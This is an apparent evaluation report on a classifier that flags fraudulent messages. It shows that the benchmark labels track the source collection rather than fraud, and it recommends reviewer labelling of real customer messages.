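| Labelling rule | "Malicious" if the message comes from one of four attack collections, "harmless" if it comes from one of three customer-service archives |
| Test set | 10,000 messages, half with each label, split from the training data at random |
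| Benchmark accuracy | 99.0% |
| Accuracy with each collection held out in turn | 83% |
| Labels that reviewers confirmed | 170 of 200, or 85% (95% interval 80% to 90%) |
| Classifier's answers that matched the reviewers' | 170 of 200, or 85% |
| Best surface-only baseline (character sequences) | 97% |
| Construct edits after which the answer changed | 27 of 90, or 30% (21% to 39%) |
| Surface edits after which the answer stayed the same | 76 of 95, or 80% (72% to 88%) |

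The labelling rule gives everything in a collection the same label, so a classifier could score 99% by recognising the collection, without recognising fraud. The lower score on held-out collections is consistent with this, but it may also be lower because those collections contain unfamiliar kinds of fraud.

The reviewers judged 100 messages with each label. They considered 26 of the "malicious" messages harmless, mostly ordinary questions that someone had posted alongside the attacks, and 4 of the "harmless" ones malicious. The classifier repeated nearly all of these errors:

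| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers say malicious | 73 | 5 |
| Reviewers say harmless | 25 | 97 |

It caught 94% of the messages that the reviewers considered malicious, but also flagged 20% of those they considered harmless. All 25 false alarms came from the attack collections, and it flagged none of the 96 harmless messages from customer-service archives. The false-alarm rate in a real product would therefore depend on how many of its customers write in the style of the attack collections, for instance when asking how to recognise a scam.

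The validation power is −0.24, the reviewers' kappa of 0.70 (85% agreement with the labels) minus the baseline's 0.94 (97% agreement). The baseline predicts the labels from character sequences better than people who understand the messages do, so the labels must partly reflect something other than fraud, and a better fraud classifier would probably score lower on this benchmark.

The edits indicate that the classifier's decisions also depend partly on wording. When the company's evaluators made a fraudulent request harmless but kept nearly the same wording, the classifier still flagged it in 63 of 90 cases. Reviewers had confirmed each of these edits, so editing mistakes are unlikely to explain the result. Rewording a message without changing the request changed the classifier's answer in 19 of 95 cases.

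On this evidence, the company can claim that its classifier distinguishes messages in the four attack collections from messages in the three archives 99% of the time, and that it agreed with human reviewers on 85% of a sample from the same collections. The company does not yet have an estimate of the classifier's accuracy on its own customers' messages. The most useful next step would be to have reviewers label a few hundred of those, including enough flagged messages to estimate how often the flags are wrong.
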